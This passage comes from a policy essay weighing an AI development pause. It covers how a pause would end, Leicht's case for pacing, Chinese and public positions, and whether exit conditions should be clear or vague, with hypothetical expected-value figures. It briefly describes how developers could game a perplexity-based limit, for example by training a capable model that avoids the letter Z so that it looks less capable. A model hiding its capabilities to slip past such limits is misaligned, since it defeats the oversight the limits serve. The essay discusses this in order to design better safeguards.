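The AI Futures Project also argues that an American pause would slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models whose outputs they could train on and less advanced algorithms to steal. The loss would therefore probably be smaller than the seven-month figure suggests, but it wouldn't disappear, because Chinese companies also do their own research.

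Häggström criticizes Amodei for being unwilling to adopt longer waiting periods unless OpenAI and other competitors do the same. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Doubt about the exit matters little to someone who would prefer even a permanent halt to going ahead.

### The case that AI would resume in worse conditions

The policy writer Anton Leicht has a different objection, which would apply even if a pause ended on time. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position.

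Leicht argues more fully in an earlier essay, *Press Play To Continue*, that the present situation is unusually lucky because developers have little spare computing power to exploit a sudden breakthrough, several private companies lead the field rather than a government or a monopolist, and democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht fears that after a pause the industry would regroup without these advantages.

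A critic replied in *contra leicht on ai pauses*, posted on the forum LessWrong, that a pause is meant to gain time to improve the situation, not to swap it for a random new one. Leicht accepted this as a fair criticism of how he had presented the argument, but argued that the situation after a pause would probably be worse. AI companies depend on investors who expect rapid growth, and might not survive a pause in their present form. Other people would still know that advanced AI was possible, and might look for methods that need fewer chips, which regulators would find harder to detect. Governments might also lead the work from the start.

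Leicht's argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. Investors could survive a halt of a few months with a known end, especially if companies kept selling access to existing models. During a ten-year pause, the industry could change as much as Leicht fears, although some of the change might be for the better. The critic doubts that it matters much which country is ahead, because a race would probably end in extinction either way.

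If Leicht's worry is right, a pause that ends as planned is worth less than the break-even example assumes. If worse conditions reduced that value from 0.92 to 0.84, the highest acceptable chance of the pause becoming permanent would fall from 15% to about 5%. If they reduced it below 0.80, no exit clause could make the pause worthwhile.

Leicht also expects politicians to leave out the difficult parts of a pause. Supporters would include people worried about jobs, energy prices and large technology companies, most of whom would have more political influence than those worried about extinction. Politicians facing an election might pass a domestic moratorium and promise to settle the international questions later. A country without a moratorium could then attract the chips, money and researchers. The critic thinks that American national security officials would prevent a purely domestic pause,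 and notes that the data-center moratorium Sanders proposed would also ban chip exports to countries without similar laws. Leicht thinks those officials can't be relied on to step in at the right moment.

For these reasons Leicht prefers pacing to a pause. He proposes combining limits on resources, safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He also thinks pacing could help the industry, because a sudden acceleration might frighten politicians into a much harsher crackdown.

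Pacing avoids the need for a restart only while development continues. A company that fails one of the safety standards has to stop until it passes, and that pause raises all the usual questions about evidence and sign-off. Leicht's plan therefore needs resumption conditions too, though a pause at one company might hurt investment less than an industry-wide halt.

### What China and the public have said

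An early American pause can work as a signal only if Chinese leaders think the danger is real. Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts do. Finke points out that leading AI figures from both countries signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This is close to a limit at the self-improvement threshold, and it suggests a minimal condition for crossing it. But the scientists didn't specify who would have to approve, and they couldn't commit their governments.

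Official cooperation is more modest. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent a false alarm from ending a pause, but governments can run one without agreeing to any limits.

Finke considers public support for limiting AI plausible in the United States and Britain, but data from most countries is sparse. The American poll mentioned earlier, in which most people wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety, comes close to measuring support for a conditional pause. But it doesn't measure doubt about the exit, because its wording implies that a satisfactory end is possible. Some of those respondents might oppose a pause that scientists could prolong for 40 years, or one that would end automatically after six months.

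### A clear exit or a vague one

A clear resumption condition should attract governments that fear a permanent pause, because they can see what would end it. But companies would also know exactly which test to beat. A vague condition is harder to game and lets governments sign without settling their differences, but they may later disagree about whether it has been met.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He hasn't said what milestone would lift the limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would help, but that companies could game it. For example,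 a developer could probably build a highly capable model that never used the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be worse, so it would look less capable than it was. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, because it is a specific measurement.

Whether a clear or a vague exit condition is better depends partly on whether a permanent halt is worse than resuming on false evidence. Suppose that a clear condition leaves a 3% chance of a permanent halt and a 15% chance that companies game the test, and that a vague condition reverses these chances. If a gamed exit is as bad as a collapse, worth 0.70, the clear condition has an expected value of 0.86 in the break-even example and the vague one 0.79, which is slightly worse than not pausing. But for anyone who thinks that resuming on false evidence would be worse than never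 resuming, the vague condition is better. People who disagree about the danger of AI will therefore tend to disagree about how to write the exit condition, even if they all want a pause.

Carlsmith warns that if governments can't keep a global halt fully effective for long, questions about safety research and approving further progress could become urgent quite quickly. If negotiators had left the exit for later, as they may be tempted to do, the parties would then have to settle those questions while hidden projects were catching up with them.

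A short first phase with a definite end might be a reasonable compromise. Fearon's model suggests that governments would agree to it sooner, and they could negotiate the later conditions after seeing whether inspections worked. But the default, meaning whether the pause ends or continues if those negotiations fail, would determine which side could get its way by holding out. Both sides would know this before signing, so they would probably have to bargain over the default at the start, even if they postponed everything else about the exit.
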